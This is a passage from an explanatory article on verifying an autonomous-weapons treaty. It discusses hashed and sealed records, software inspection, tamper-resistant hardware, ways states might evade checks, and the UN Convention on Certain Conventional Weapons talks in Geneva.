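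The simplest way to cheat is to record nothing. To detect this, investigators would need a separate count, as with chip-hours, for example of missiles issued and returned. If a unit used 60 missiles and has records for 52, it has to explain the other eight. Wreckage and witnesses can also reveal an unrecorded attack. Small drones that a unit buys or builds itself may never appear in the count.

If the treaty body receives a hash after each attack, it learns how many attacks take place and when. The state could combine a day's records into a single Merkle root, the kind of combined hash that developers can use for a model's weights, and send that at midnight. This would keep the number of attacks secret, but give the state up to a day to invent its records. Sending a root every minute, including minutes when nothing happened, would reveal less than sending a hash after each attack and leave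 little time for forgery. But it needs a connection that works in wartime, and jammed communications are one of the main reasons militaries want autonomous weapons.

### Inspecting the weapon itself

*AI Verification* (2021), Matthew Mittelsteadt's report for CSET, describes how inspectors could examine an AI weapon without learning all its secrets. They would look only at the parts that could contain the function being checked. Hashes would let them check on a later visit that the software had not changed. Mittelsteadt also considered monitoring the electromagnetic signals that processors give off, which might reveal a change between visits.

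Inspectors could check a rule about what a weapon can do, such as a ban on software that selects human targets. They would test the software, record its hash and return at short notice to see whether it has changed. But a crew can load different software in minutes once the inspectors have gone, and would have most reason to do so in a war, when inspections would probably stop. Petrie and colleagues considered putting their secure hardware into drones to confirm which limits are programmed in, but they say it would be very difficult to ensure that nobody swaps the chip once a conflict begins.

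An inspection could confirm that the lock and recorder are present and that the weapon can't fire without them. Sealed records would then show what happened between inspections. A state that removed the lock in wartime would still go undetected for a while, but wrecked weapons on the battlefield could reveal the removal.

### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a result. In November 2025, a resolution urging the group to finish its work with a view to future negotiations passed a UN General Assembly committee by 156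 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against.

Verification has been a minor part of this work. The 2024 and 2025 drafts dealt mainly with which weapons to prohibit and how much human control to require. They left each state to ensure its own compliance by reviewing the legality of new weapons and by training and investigating its own forces, and did not provide for international inspectors.

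A military could start keeping sealed records for its own investigations without waiting for a treaty, and deposit the hashes with a neutral country. Doing so early would be in its own interest, since a hash can help answer an accusation only if the military deposited it beforehand.
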